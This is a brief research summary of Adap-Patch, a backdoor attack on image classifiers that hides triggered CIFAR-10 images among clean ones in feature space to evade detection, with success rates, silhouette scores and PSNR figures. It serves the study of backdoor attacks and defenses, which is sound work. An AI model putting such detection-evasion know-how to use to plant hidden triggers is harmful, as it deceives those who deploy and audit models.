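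Adap-Patch hides triggered images among clean ones in the network's features by weakening the link between the trigger and the target class during training. The attack succeeded at least 80% of the time in 13 of its 15 runs. Its silhouette score never exceeded 0.20, while the lowest among 28 models with other attacks was 0.37. The trigger still makes large changes to the images, up to 233 levels on CIFAR-10 test images, with a PSNR of 18.2 dB.
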